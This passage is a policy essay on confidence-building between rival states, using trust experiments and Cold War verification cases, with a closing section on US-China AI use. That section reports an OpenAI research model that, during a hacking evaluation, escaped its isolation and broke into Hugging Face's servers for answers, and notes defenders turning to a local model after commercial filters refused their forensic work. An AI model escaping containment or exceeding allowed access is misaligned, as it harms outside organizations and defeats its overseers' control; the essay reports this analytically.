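In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had 66 more students play the push–pull game, but let them propose how to split the stakes between rounds. The computer picked one of the two proposals at random. Among the 44 students who played 20 games, the share who usually proposed a smaller first round rose from 36 per cent in the first six games to 54 per cent in the last six. Among the 22 who played 40 games, it rose from 45 to 64 per cent. Both groups were small, but in each the average proposal moved steadily towards a smaller first round.

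Over the last ten games of the 20-game sessions, the pairs also earned about 10 per cent more in total than pairs whose stakes the computer had set, and about 19 per cent more when the split was close to even. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that players learn something about their partners from the partners' proposals. When a player proposed a nearly even split and a different, nearly even split came up, the player could tell that the partner had proposed it. In later games, such players were about 33 percentage points more likely to push in the first round than players who could see that their partner had wanted a very different kind of game.

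If governments reason in the same way, the first project a government proposes is evidence of how trustworthy it is. Washington would learn more from a Chinese offer to share the operating logs of a large dam than from China's agreement to an American plan for sharing rainfall data. But a government that understood this could make a generous proposal just to look trustworthy.

### The cost of testing a partner

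In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) asked whether it is always worth testing a partner first. In their experiment, 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz played a game in which a sender chose how far to trust a receiver, who either returned the trust or kept most of the gains. In the basic version, a sender who offered no trust got 24 points. Low trust gave the sender 32 points if the receiver returned it and 20 if not, while high trust gave 56 if returned and nothing if not. In any single round, the receiver earned more by cheating. After each round, the game had a three in four chance of continuing, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

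Some students could choose among no, low, medium and high trust, while others could choose only between no trust and high trust. In every version, one of the eight receivers in each session was a computer program that always returned trust.

Most senders who could start small did so, but this did not always increase joint gains. In the basic version, pairs achieved 33 per cent of the possible joint gains when senders could build up trust gradually, and 46 per cent when they had to trust fully or not at all. Enough receivers were honest to make full trust worthwhile, so starting small only delayed the gains. Gradual trust did better when three more of the eight receivers were programs that always cheated and senders had less to gain from trust. Pairs then achieved 13 per cent of the possible gains with gradual trust and 1 per cent without it, because most senders who faced the all-or-nothing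 choice stopped trusting anyone. Two intermediate versions showed no clear difference in joint gains.

Washington and Beijing are probably closer to the version with many cheats, so these results favour small steps for them. But the results also support the worry that insincere partners will behave well until more is at stake. In the first round of the basic version, human receivers returned low trust 59 per cent of the time and high trust only 24 per cent. If everyone who returned high trust would also have returned low trust, at most 40 per cent of those who returned low trust would have returned high trust. In the version where senders gained less but there were no extra cheats, that figure was 77 per cent. Both estimates are rough because few senders began with high trust.

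Receivers also tended to be more honest when senders could only trust them fully or not at all. Kartal and colleagues suggest that frequent testing may signal distrust and discourage people who would otherwise behave well. If so, an American proposal to start with something trivial could offend Chinese officials who, according to Xiao, see trust as a precondition for cooperation.

### When nobody gains by cheating

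Cooperation can also fail between honest partners if each doubts that the others will do their part. In July 2010, 256 people, mostly students, played a game about this problem in groups of four at Renmin University in Beijing. In each round, every player had 20 points and could put a fixed stake into a common pool or keep it. If all four contributed, each got the stake back and the same amount again. If anyone held back, those who had contributed lost their stakes. With a stake of 14, four contributors would each finish the round with 34 points. If one player held back, that player would still have 20 and the other three would have 6 each, so nobody could gain by holding back when the others contributed.

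The experimenters compared three main schedules over twelve rounds, with 18 groups in each. All groups faced a stake of 14 from the seventh round on.

| Stake in rounds 1–6 | Groups that succeeded in round 7 | Groups that succeeded in round 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 throughout | 17% | 17% |
| 2 throughout | 33% | 33% |
| 2, rising by 2 each round | 67% | 61% |

Starting with a low stake wasn't enough to keep groups succeeding once the stake rose. About 70 per cent of the groups that played for 2 points succeeded in the sixth round, but this fell to 33 per cent when the stake jumped to 14. The share of players who contributed fell by only about 15 percentage points, but one refusal was enough to make a group of four fail. A joint project that depends on several agencies has the same weakness. If each of four agencies delivers its data 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all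 four will deliver only about 66 per cent of the time.

After the twelfth round, the experimenters mixed the players into new groups and kept the stake at 14. In the first round with the new groups, 86 per cent of those who had experienced the gradual schedule contributed, compared with 74 per cent of the others. Players from the gradual schedule had brought some trust to their new groups, but many of them contributed and lost their stakes, so the difference had disappeared by the second round.

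In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber increased the number of partners instead of the stakes. Students at several American universities chose an effort level from 1 to 7, and their pay depended on their own choice and the lowest choice in the group. If everyone chose 7, each earned 90 cents. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 lost 30 cents, while a player who chose 1 always earned 30 cents. In all five groups that started with twelve members, the lowest choice fell to 1.

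Twelve other groups began with two members and grew to twelve, nearly always by one person at a time. In nine of them, newcomers could see the lowest choice from every earlier round. At full size, the lowest choice was still 7 in three of these groups, between 3 and 5 in three, and 1 in three. In the three groups whose newcomers did not know the history, the lowest choice had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports more success with groups that could merge and whose members could leave. In most of the communities studied, large groups reached efficient outcomes, and people who doubted at first eventually went along with the others.

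Officials move to other posts, so a long joint project would keep taking in newcomers. Weber's results suggest that both teams should give newcomers the full record of what each side delivered. Weber also mentions a later experiment in which four participants acted as managers and chose how quickly their groups grew. All four grew their groups too fast at first, and two then started over more slowly and succeeded.

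### Early tests of Osgood's proposal

Osgood's plan for reducing tension led psychologists to study a different kind of small step, the announced concession. In one experiment, 96 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same conflict as push–pull, against a simulated opponent. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds. It then announced a conciliatory policy to some players and carried it out, though it retaliated in some cases. It played the others as before. The results supported the prediction that the announced policy would increase cooperation.

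Lindskold and Finch (1981) studied the wording of the promise in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*. Their 48 players faced a simulated opponent for 30 rounds. After the tenth round, some received a handwritten note promising cooperation if they cooperated too, some received an unconditional promise, as Osgood's method calls for, and some received nothing.

A willingness to retaliate may also matter. In another experiment, players faced opponents that first answered penalties with penalties and later began to make honest promises. When the promises began, players cooperated more with an opponent that had matched their penalties than with opponents whose penalties had been of a different size. The advantage faded, perhaps because the opponent kept cooperating even when players exploited it.

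The opponent in these experiments followed a script, so the results show how people respond to conciliation but not whether a real rival would offer or sustain it. In an earlier study, 64 pairs of male students played each other in a game that allowed degrees of cooperation, and some pairs became peaceful and others hostile.

### Trust in an automated adviser

In all these games, the larger task is the same as the smaller one with more at stake, so a player who can push 3 points can also push 7. The program that always returned trust in Vienna and Konstanz did so at every level, so its behaviour at low stakes perfectly predicted its behaviour at high stakes. A flood forecaster's record at low stakes does not guarantee the same behaviour at high stakes.

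People's trust in automated advisers also depends only loosely on how accurate they are. Psychologists have found that people often stop using a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it has done better than human forecasters. A mistake on an easy task also tends to damage trust more than a mistake on a hard one. An engineer who catches the shared system confusing litres with gallons may stop relying on its flood forecasts, although the two skills have little to do with each other.

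Too much trust is just as likely to be a problem when tasks get harder. Suppose a system is right on 95 per cent of easy satellite images and 65 per cent of hard ones, while an analyst working alone is right on 75 per cent of the hard ones. If the analyst learns to follow the system on easy images and keeps following it on hard ones, their accuracy on the hard images will fall from 75 to 65 per cent.

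During a joint project, the two governments could check with little effort whether their teams were trusting the AI system out of habit. Before each harder stage, both teams would write down how often they expected the system to be right, and afterwards they would compare their estimates with its actual accuracy. A team that kept expecting 95 per cent when the system was achieving 65 would be trusting it out of habit.

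### From students to governments

The players risked little. The Wisconsin students earned at most $24, and those in Beijing earned about $3, enough for a day or two of ordinary meals on campus. Higher stakes may make people more careful, but also more tempted to cheat. The experimenters also fixed and enforced the rules. A player who pushed 9 points knew that exactly 9 points would reach the partner, whereas governments can disagree about what they promised and whether they delivered it.

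Anonymity is another difference. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson promised players that nobody would ever be able to connect them with their decisions. Washington and Beijing know whom they are dealing with and will have to deal with each other again. That gives them more reason to cooperate than strangers who meet for two rounds, but they also have old grievances against each other.

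Players also learned the result of each round immediately. In Beijing they learned only whether the whole group had contributed, not how many people had held back. Groups that failed once rarely recovered, even though nobody had anything to gain by cheating. A flood project could break down in the same way if a forecast failed and neither side could tell whether the cause was a broken gauge, a withheld reading or a fault in the model. Shared logs of which data arrived, and when, would make such a breakdown less likely.

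Finally, each player made decisions alone. In a government, the weather service might want to continue while the security services want to stop, and a new leader might overrule both. The group games resemble this a little, since one reluctant member can spoil the result for everyone. But they have no equivalent of a minister who orders the others to contribute, or of an agency that cheats without telling the rest of its government.

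## Earlier confidence-building between rival states

Governments have also tried small steps outside the laboratory, using navies, ministries and spies. Four things matter in each case: how much was at stake, what each side could see of the other's conduct, whether a deeper step followed, and whether the arrangement held in a crisis. The Cold War record is mixed, but better than the American–Chinese one. The closest parallel to testing a shared AI tool was in 1988, when American and Soviet physicists measured each other's nuclear explosions.

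### The hotline

In 1958, Schelling was one of two people who first proposed a direct line between the American and Soviet leaders, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). Negotiations stalled until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how badly the two leaders needed a fast way to reach each other. The United States presented its plan that December, and the Soviet Union accepted it in April 1963. The Stanley Center (2020) describes the line as the first exception to a stalemate in arms control. The line was a teletype because officials worried that a telephone call would invite outbursts and mistranslations.

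On the day the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement, Kennedy (1963) called it a first step and hoped that broader agreements would follow. Within seven weeks the two countries and Britain had signed the treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. The hotline probably deserves little credit for the treaty, since diplomats had been working on a test ban for years and the Cuban missile crisis had made Washington and Moscow keener on both agreements.

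The leaders first used the line in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. They sent nothing during the three weeks while the crisis built up, and then 19 messages in six days. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, about the attack, and Kosygin passed the information to Egypt. Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten Soviet action, "including military", if the United States did not restrain Israel.

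The State Department's history, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, treats the hotline's use in 1967 as proof of its worth because it helped prevent a misunderstanding about American fleet movements. Simon and Simon are more sceptical. They think Moscow saw the line as one diplomatic tool among many, and that its speed could leave leaders without information from slower sources. During the exchange over Kosygin's threat, for example, a Soviet intelligence officer was due to sound out an American official over lunch about what would happen if Moscow intervened, but the matter was settled before they ate.

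Another episode from that week suggests that a message over such a line is more believable when the recipient can check it independently. The Soviet press had accused the United States of joining the attack on Egypt, and Johnson told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its own ships in the Mediterranean, which reported that American planes had not taken part, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media. A Chinese official who hears over the new incident channel that an American model has escaped by accident will usually have no comparable way to check.

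### Ships and aircraft

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships sometimes bumped each other, and aircraft flew threateningly close. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 banned mock attacks on the other side's ships and required surveillance vessels to keep a safe distance. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it also routed complaints through naval attachés and required a yearly meeting, but it did not limit the size of either fleet. The stakes were moderate because a collision could kill sailors or start a fight, but most breaches caused only a scare. Breaches were also easy to see, since a captain would know at once if another ship had nearly rammed his.

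The first annual review took place in Washington in 1973. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes how the head of the Soviet delegation, Admiral Alekseyev, arrived without his luggage, which had missed a connection in New York. His host, Vice Admiral Weinel, falsely told him that the Americans were still searching it. Weinel never understood why he had said this, but Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was. The two delegations went on to agree on a protocol that extended protection to merchant ships.

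The agreement had a hard test that October, when the two fleets faced each other in the eastern Mediterranean during another Arab–Israeli war. The American commander signalled his Soviet counterpart to stop aiming guns and missiles at American ships, as the agreement required. Moscow ordered its ships to comply more closely, but a week later they were rehearsing attacks on the American carriers.

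The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement (IncSea) held up better in the 1980s. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes eight incidents around the USS Harlan County in April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to complain about violations, and the American delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish excursions. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. Washington protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped. In 1989, when a Soviet destroyer's shell exploded in front of an American patrol plane, Moscow expressed regret within days, according to the Los Angeles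 Times' *Soviets Apologize for Firing Shell Near U.S. Plane*. Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reported that the two navies were still reaffirming the agreement that year, after a series of close passes by Russian aircraft.

Most of this testimony comes from officers who took part and had reason to be proud of their work. But John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's Navy Secretary, who had little sympathy for the Soviet fleet, said in 1985 that incidents were far rarer than in the 1960s. The arrangement probably lasted because neither navy wanted collisions and the same small circle of officers handled every complaint. One American delegate thought the Soviet navy also liked having its own direct channel to the Americans, which set it apart from the other Soviet services. The officers never moved on to limiting their fleets.

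### Troops on exercise

The Helsinki rules of 1975 required a state to announce a large military exercise three weeks ahead but let it choose whether to invite observers. In September 1981, while the trade union Solidarity was challenging Poland's communist government, the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise in its western regions without saying how many troops would take part. The United States called this a breach, but other countries could do little about it because the rules gave them no right to visit and count the troops.

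The Stockholm agreement of September 1986 allowed states to demand inspections that the host could not refuse. It also lowered the threshold for giving notice of military exercises to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and lengthened the notice to six weeks. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, and that December the two governments signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had much more intrusive inspections. This is the clearest Cold War example of small measures growing into large ones. The process took twelve years from the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, and the Stockholm talks, which opened in January 1984, made little progress until Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

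These rules could not stop a government that had decided on war. In February 2022 Ukraine used their successor, the Vienna Document, to demand an explanation of the Russian troops massing near its border. Russia did not answer and invaded later that month.

### Two ways to measure a nuclear test

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were complying, but the US Senate did not ratify the treaty, and each side accused the other of cheating. By the mid-1980s, about 160 such accusations were on file in Geneva, according to *Side-by-Side as Equals*, a 1996 round table of weapons scientists in *Los Alamos Science*.

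Much of the quarrel was about measurement, and it went on for years because the two available methods both needed calibration. The older method relies on distant seismometers, as van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain. Analysts average the magnitude of the waves recorded at many stations and convert it into a yield with a formula:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

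The constants A and B came from explosions of known size in Nevada and the Sahara. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does, so a Soviet test looks larger than an American one of the same yield unless analysts correct for the difference. When analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, they estimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

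In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields needed a correction. They recommended a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid ever underestimating a test. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the American charges of "likely" Soviet violations that continued through the 1980s.

Officials put the uncertainty of the seismic method at a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that the Soviet Union might therefore be testing at 300 kilotons undetected. But only about one 300-kiloton test in 40 would give a reading of 150 or less, so a state could not count on hiding such a violation. A test of exactly 150 kilotons would read above the limit half the time, so a state that tested at the limit could appear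 to violate it.

Reagan wanted a different instrument, called CORRTEX, which Los Alamos scientists had begun developing in 1975. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and they calculate the yield from how fast it shortens. Washington claimed the method was accurate to within about 30 per cent for large tests in familiar kinds of rock.

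CORRTEX estimates also depended on accurate distance measurements and knowledge of the rock. Near the treaty limit, an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb changed the estimate by about 50 kilotons. For a 62-kiloton test in granite, the average estimate was either 110 or 60 kilotons, depending on which few milliseconds of data the analyst used. Analysts needed experience with that rock to know which data to choose.

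### Nevada and Semipalatinsk, 1988

In September 1987 the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to full-scale talks, aiming to try out verification methods together in a Joint Verification Experiment. Each side visited the other's test site the following January. The twenty people in the American group were the first Americans to visit the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The two governments signed the detailed agreement at the Moscow summit in May.

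The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded one nuclear device on their own territory in 1988 while teams from both countries measured the yield on site. The American test took place in Nevada on 17 August and the Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September.

The Nevada results were awkward for Washington. Its two CORRTEX cables reportedly measured 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the limit. According to the Soviet news agency TASS, Soviet seismologists got 140, the planned yield, using the distant method that American officials had called unreliable. The State Department announced that the test had complied with the treaty. This was reasonable, since an instrument accurate to 30 per cent can easily read 163 when the true figure is 140. But the Americans had been much less willing to make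 that allowance for Soviet tests. The figures for the Soviet explosion stayed secret, apparently because Washington refused to release them even though Moscow had agreed.

Hecker (2017), who directed Los Alamos at the time, writes that the governments signed a new protocol in June 1990 and that the treaty entered into force that December. The protocol provided for both the cable method and seismic monitoring. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that seismic monitoring applied to tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons.

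The scientists kept in touch. Americans visited the closed Soviet weapons cities in 1990 and 1991, and the laboratory directors exchanged visits in February 1992, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Science Collaboration*. After the Soviet Union collapsed, these contacts helped the laboratories work together to secure nuclear material across Russia. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought getting to know the American physicists had mattered more than the measuring procedures.

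The experiment is an uncertain model for a flood project for two reasons. First, each team could compare its own measurements of the explosion with the other's, so neither had to rely entirely on equipment from the other's laboratories. This is closer to two governments running separate AI models and comparing the answers than to sharing one model. Second, the experiment was not low-stakes, because each country admitted its rival to some of its most secret sites to watch a nuclear weapon explode. The two countries limited the danger by agreeing in advance on the place, the date and the quantity to measure. A narrow but serious step fits Kydd's model of reassurance better than a merely harmless one.

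### Was the experiment a way to delay?

Van der Vink and Paine consider the dispute over measurement largely spurious. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. CORRTEX requires a hole drilled beside the bomb before the test, so it cannot detect secret tests and would be useless for policing a complete ban, which the Reagan administration opposed. Frank Gaffney, a recently departed Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban regarded CORRTEX's limitations as "virtues", because time spent on it would delay demands for something stricter.

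The critics had interests of their own. Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group that had put seismometers around the Soviet test site in 1986 under a private agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. But Gaffney, who was on the other side of the argument, described the same strategy, which makes the critics' account hard to dismiss.

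If they are right, the experiment gave Washington a way out of a position it had talked itself into more than it resolved a scientific doubt. Joint trials of an AI tool could serve a reluctant government in the same way. It could ask for another two years of flood forecasts, then for trials on a second river, without ever applying the tool to missiles. One safeguard would be to write down, before the trials begin, how accurate the tool must be and for which treaty task.

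### The American–Chinese record

American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began an exchange in 1994 on ways to guard and account for nuclear material and to verify arms control. In 1998 they demonstrated safeguards equipment together in Beijing. The exchange collapsed within about a year, as a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Few people in Washington had a reason to defend it, because nothing depended on it comparable to the treaty behind the Soviet–American experiment, which both governments had wanted to bring into force.

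Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, lists later failures that have different causes. In 2015 the two governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give their companies an advantage. Detected Chinese intrusions into American companies became rarer around that time, but the decline had begun about a year before the pledge, and American officials later accused China of breaking it. Investigators can sometimes trace a break-in to a country, but it is much harder to prove that its government meant to help a particular company, and neither side would accept the other's judgment on that.

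Political disputes interrupted other contacts. In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to consult regularly on safety at sea, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled these consultations and other military talks, and suspended cooperation on climate and law enforcement. The US Navy faced a similar choice in 1980 and went ahead with its scheduled meeting in Moscow.

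In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two ministries had set up for emergencies, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Beijing later said that the shootdown had not created a proper atmosphere for talking. If Beijing agrees to talk only when it considers relations good enough, an emergency line is likely to fail during a crisis.

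### Which came first, the measures or the trust?

The table compares the cases. The second column bears most directly on whether the measures produced trust or appeared because relations had already improved.

| Measure | Relations when agreed | What each side could check | What followed | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Easing after Cuba | Very little through the line itself | Partial test ban | Both leaders shared information and Kosygin made a threat, 1967 |
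| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Détente | Ships and aircraft at close range | Cover for merchant ships | Strained in 1973, held in 1980 and 1983 |
| Helsinki, 1975 | Détente | Exercises, if invited | Stockholm rules | Incomplete notice, 1981 |
| Stockholm, 1986 | Thaw | Exercises, by inspection | Missile treaty with inspections | Russia ignored the successor rules, 2022 |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Thaw | The yield of two explosions | Treaty protocol, laboratory contacts | No comparable test |
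| US–China laboratories, 1994 | Mixed | Equipment shown in joint work | No deeper agreement | Ended amid spying charges |
| US–China cyber pledge, 2015 | Tense | Some break-ins, not their purpose | No lasting limits | Lapsed |
| US–China defence line, 2008 | Fairly calm | Whether anyone answered | Little | Call not connected, 2023 |

Every Cold War measure here came when relations were improving, which suggests that the measures were mostly a result of the improvement. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls the 1988 experiment "a product of the thaw" under Gorbachev. PONARS Eurasia's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Lab-to-Lab Cooperation* adds that weapons scientists could not have cooperated in this way without explicit permission from their governments. However, one participant, Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, credited the step-by-step work with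 building trust between the teams. These accounts are compatible if Avrorin meant trust between physicists, and Gorbachev and Reagan made the decision to let them meet.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement also survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of the Korean airliner, which gives some support to the defenders' view that such measures do more than reflect current relations between governments. Good relations helped the navies sign the agreement, but it lasted because both found it useful. The groundwork for these measures was often older than the thaw, too. Washington suggested talks on naval incidents four years before the agreement, and engineers first used CORRTEX in a test twelve years before the joint experiment, so both the proposal and the technology were available when relations improved.

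The most defensible case for joint AI trials while relations are bad is that they would prepare methods, contacts and test data for use when relations improve. The historical record gives much less reason to expect the trials themselves to improve relations.

Eight cases cannot show how often small steps work, because historians and participants write about measures that led somewhere, and forgotten ones rarely appear in a comparison like this. Even if confidence-building had no effect and relations improved after half of all such measures anyway, a writer who looked at 20 measures could expect to find about ten apparent successes. The cases are better at refuting sweeping claims. One naval agreement that worked in 1983 is enough to show that a measure can hold in a crisis, and one unanswered call is enough to show that installing a telephone does not ensure an answer.

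### A cable and an AI model

The physicists of 1988 understood their instruments better than the testers of a shared AI tool would understand theirs. A CORRTEX cable obeys the same physics every time, and engineers can list its main sources of error, such as the distance to the bomb and the kind of rock. Nobody can write a comparable list for a large AI model. Even with well-understood instruments, analysts made large errors when they applied a formula from Nevada to Alaska, where only the rock was different. Moving an AI tool from river gauges to missile sites would be a much bigger change, and it has no known correction term.

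Retraining a model changes the instrument itself, as if someone had replaced the cable with a new design between the two explosions. The governments could freeze one version, but it would gradually become outdated, for instance by missing new kinds of camouflage. If they accepted updates, they would have to calibrate each new version. This would be easier than calibrating the cable, because a calibration explosion is expensive and rare, whereas a new model could rerun all 73,000 old flood forecasts cheaply. The developer might have trained the model on those same floods, though, so each government would need to keep some cases secret for testing.

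Seismologists could also reduce their errors by combining estimates from different kinds of wave. If each of *n* independent methods is uncertain by a factor of *K*, the combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of *K* to the power 1/√*n*. Three methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, give a combined factor of about 1.5. Copies of one AI model are not independent, so inspectors would do better to check the model against a seismometer or an analyst who has not seen its answer.

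## How Americans and Chinese already use each other's AI models

Many American companies now run Chinese AI models, which they only have to download. In 1988, by contrast, American and Soviet physicists needed a signed agreement before they could take their instruments to each other's nuclear test sites.

No published account of the talks describes the two governments using the same AI system for a shared task. The nearest public example is US government testing of Chinese models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, has checked models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for unsafe behaviour, using American models as a benchmark, according to an essay by Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper in The Wire China. These tests give the US government evidence about a Chinese product, but they do not give the two governments a shared record.

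### How much Americans use Chinese models

In September 2026 pollsters questioned nearly 400 people who make decisions about AI at American companies. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures published the results in *2026* (2026), its report on business use of AI. Open-weight models accounted for 19 per cent of the companies' usage but only 4 per cent of their spending on models. The Chinese newspaper reporter 岳 (2026) writes in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* ("Global business spending on AI reaches $176.8 billion") that Chinese models took 89 per cent of the open-weight spending. That is about 3.6 per cent of the companies' total spending on models. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate their share.

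Price explains the gap between usage and spending. Developers charge by the token, a small unit of text, and a million tokens cost $0.13 on average from an open-weight model and $0.70 from a closed one. At those prices, a 19 per cent share of usage should produce a share of spending of

(0.19 × 0.13) ÷ (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4 per cent.

Much higher figures circulate, mostly from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Chinese models handled 4.5 per cent of American companies' tokens there in the first half of 2025, according to 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI* ("American companies increasingly like using Chinese AI"), and about 60 per cent by the middle of 2026, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. Worldwide, Chinese models among the marketplace's top nine handled 111 trillion of its 210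 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter's figures exclude requests that customers send directly to a developer.

Few American companies use such marketplaces. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, which draws on spending by the financial company's customers, found that 5.8 per cent of businesses that paid for AI in June 2026 used one. Fortune (2026) reported that the share rose to 6.1 per cent in July. Of the businesses that used one in June, 96.4 per cent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese models are therefore popular with a small group of heavy users, who mostly use them alongside American ones.

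These users talk mainly about cost. Lindy, a start-up with 25 employees, was paying more for AI than for its staff. In June it switched from Anthropic's Claude to a DeepSeek model and its costs fell by about 95 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026), a Chinese news report on American companies' use of cheap models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models the default for its engineers' routine work, such as summarising documents and reviewing code. *Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models come from* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, used a Chinese model for calendar and email.

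Most of these are low-stakes tasks, although a missed flaw in an exchange's code could be expensive. Many users reach Chinese models through hosting companies that keep the data in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). This lets them use the models without having to trust the makers with their data.

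Chinese use of American models is harder to count because much of it breaks the rules. All About Industries' *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* reports that Anthropic has blocked users in mainland China and Hong Kong since July 2024, and majority Chinese-controlled companies everywhere since September 2025. Its programming tool, Claude Code, has remained popular with Chinese programmers anyway. Chinese users can freely download American open-weight models, but the strongest American models are closed and available only through companies that may not want Chinese customers.

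### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, an American company, runs a large library of AI models and data that anyone can download. In July 2026 it used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in that turned out to have been done by American models.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced the usual safeguards and meant to keep the models off the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Copies of an unreleased research model, stuck on such tasks, got around the isolation and began searching other companies' systems for answers. They entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and obtained some private data and login credentials.

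Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an automated system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its staff then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. As Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes, they first sent the records to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. It helped them work out the order of events, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

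When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and admitted its part on 21 July.

Commentators have since credited GLM-5.2 with a larger role than Hugging Face did. Xiao writes that it helped contain the OpenAI agent. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, also credits it with detecting the breach. But Hugging Face does not name the model that sorted its alerts, and it credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis. OpenAI (2026) partly supports Xiao's account, since its first notice says Hugging Face had begun both containment and analysis with open-source models. Hugging Face's staff still had to close the flaw, rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials. GLM-5.2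 presumably helped them decide which credentials to replace, and so contributed indirectly to containment.

### What Hugging Face was trusting

Hugging Face recommended a model that defenders can run themselves because no outside company can refuse the work, and because the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stay within the defender's organization. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said open models let the staff work "without asking anyone's permission", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Neither reason depends on the honesty of Z.ai or the Chinese government, and an equally capable American open-weight model would have served just as well.

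The company did have to trust the model's answers. An engineer can check an event the model reports against the records, but it is much harder to notice one it left out. Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack when it began the analysis. If it had been a Chinese intelligence agency, a Chinese developer might have had a reason to train its model to overlook that agency's methods. There is no evidence that Z.ai did this. Still, the case would be better evidence of trust in a Chinese developer if Hugging Face had suspected a Chinese attacker and used GLM-5.2 anyway.

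The choice also depended partly on circumstances. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work, so Hugging Face may have an American option next time. Delangue's business depends on open models, which gives him an interest in praising them.

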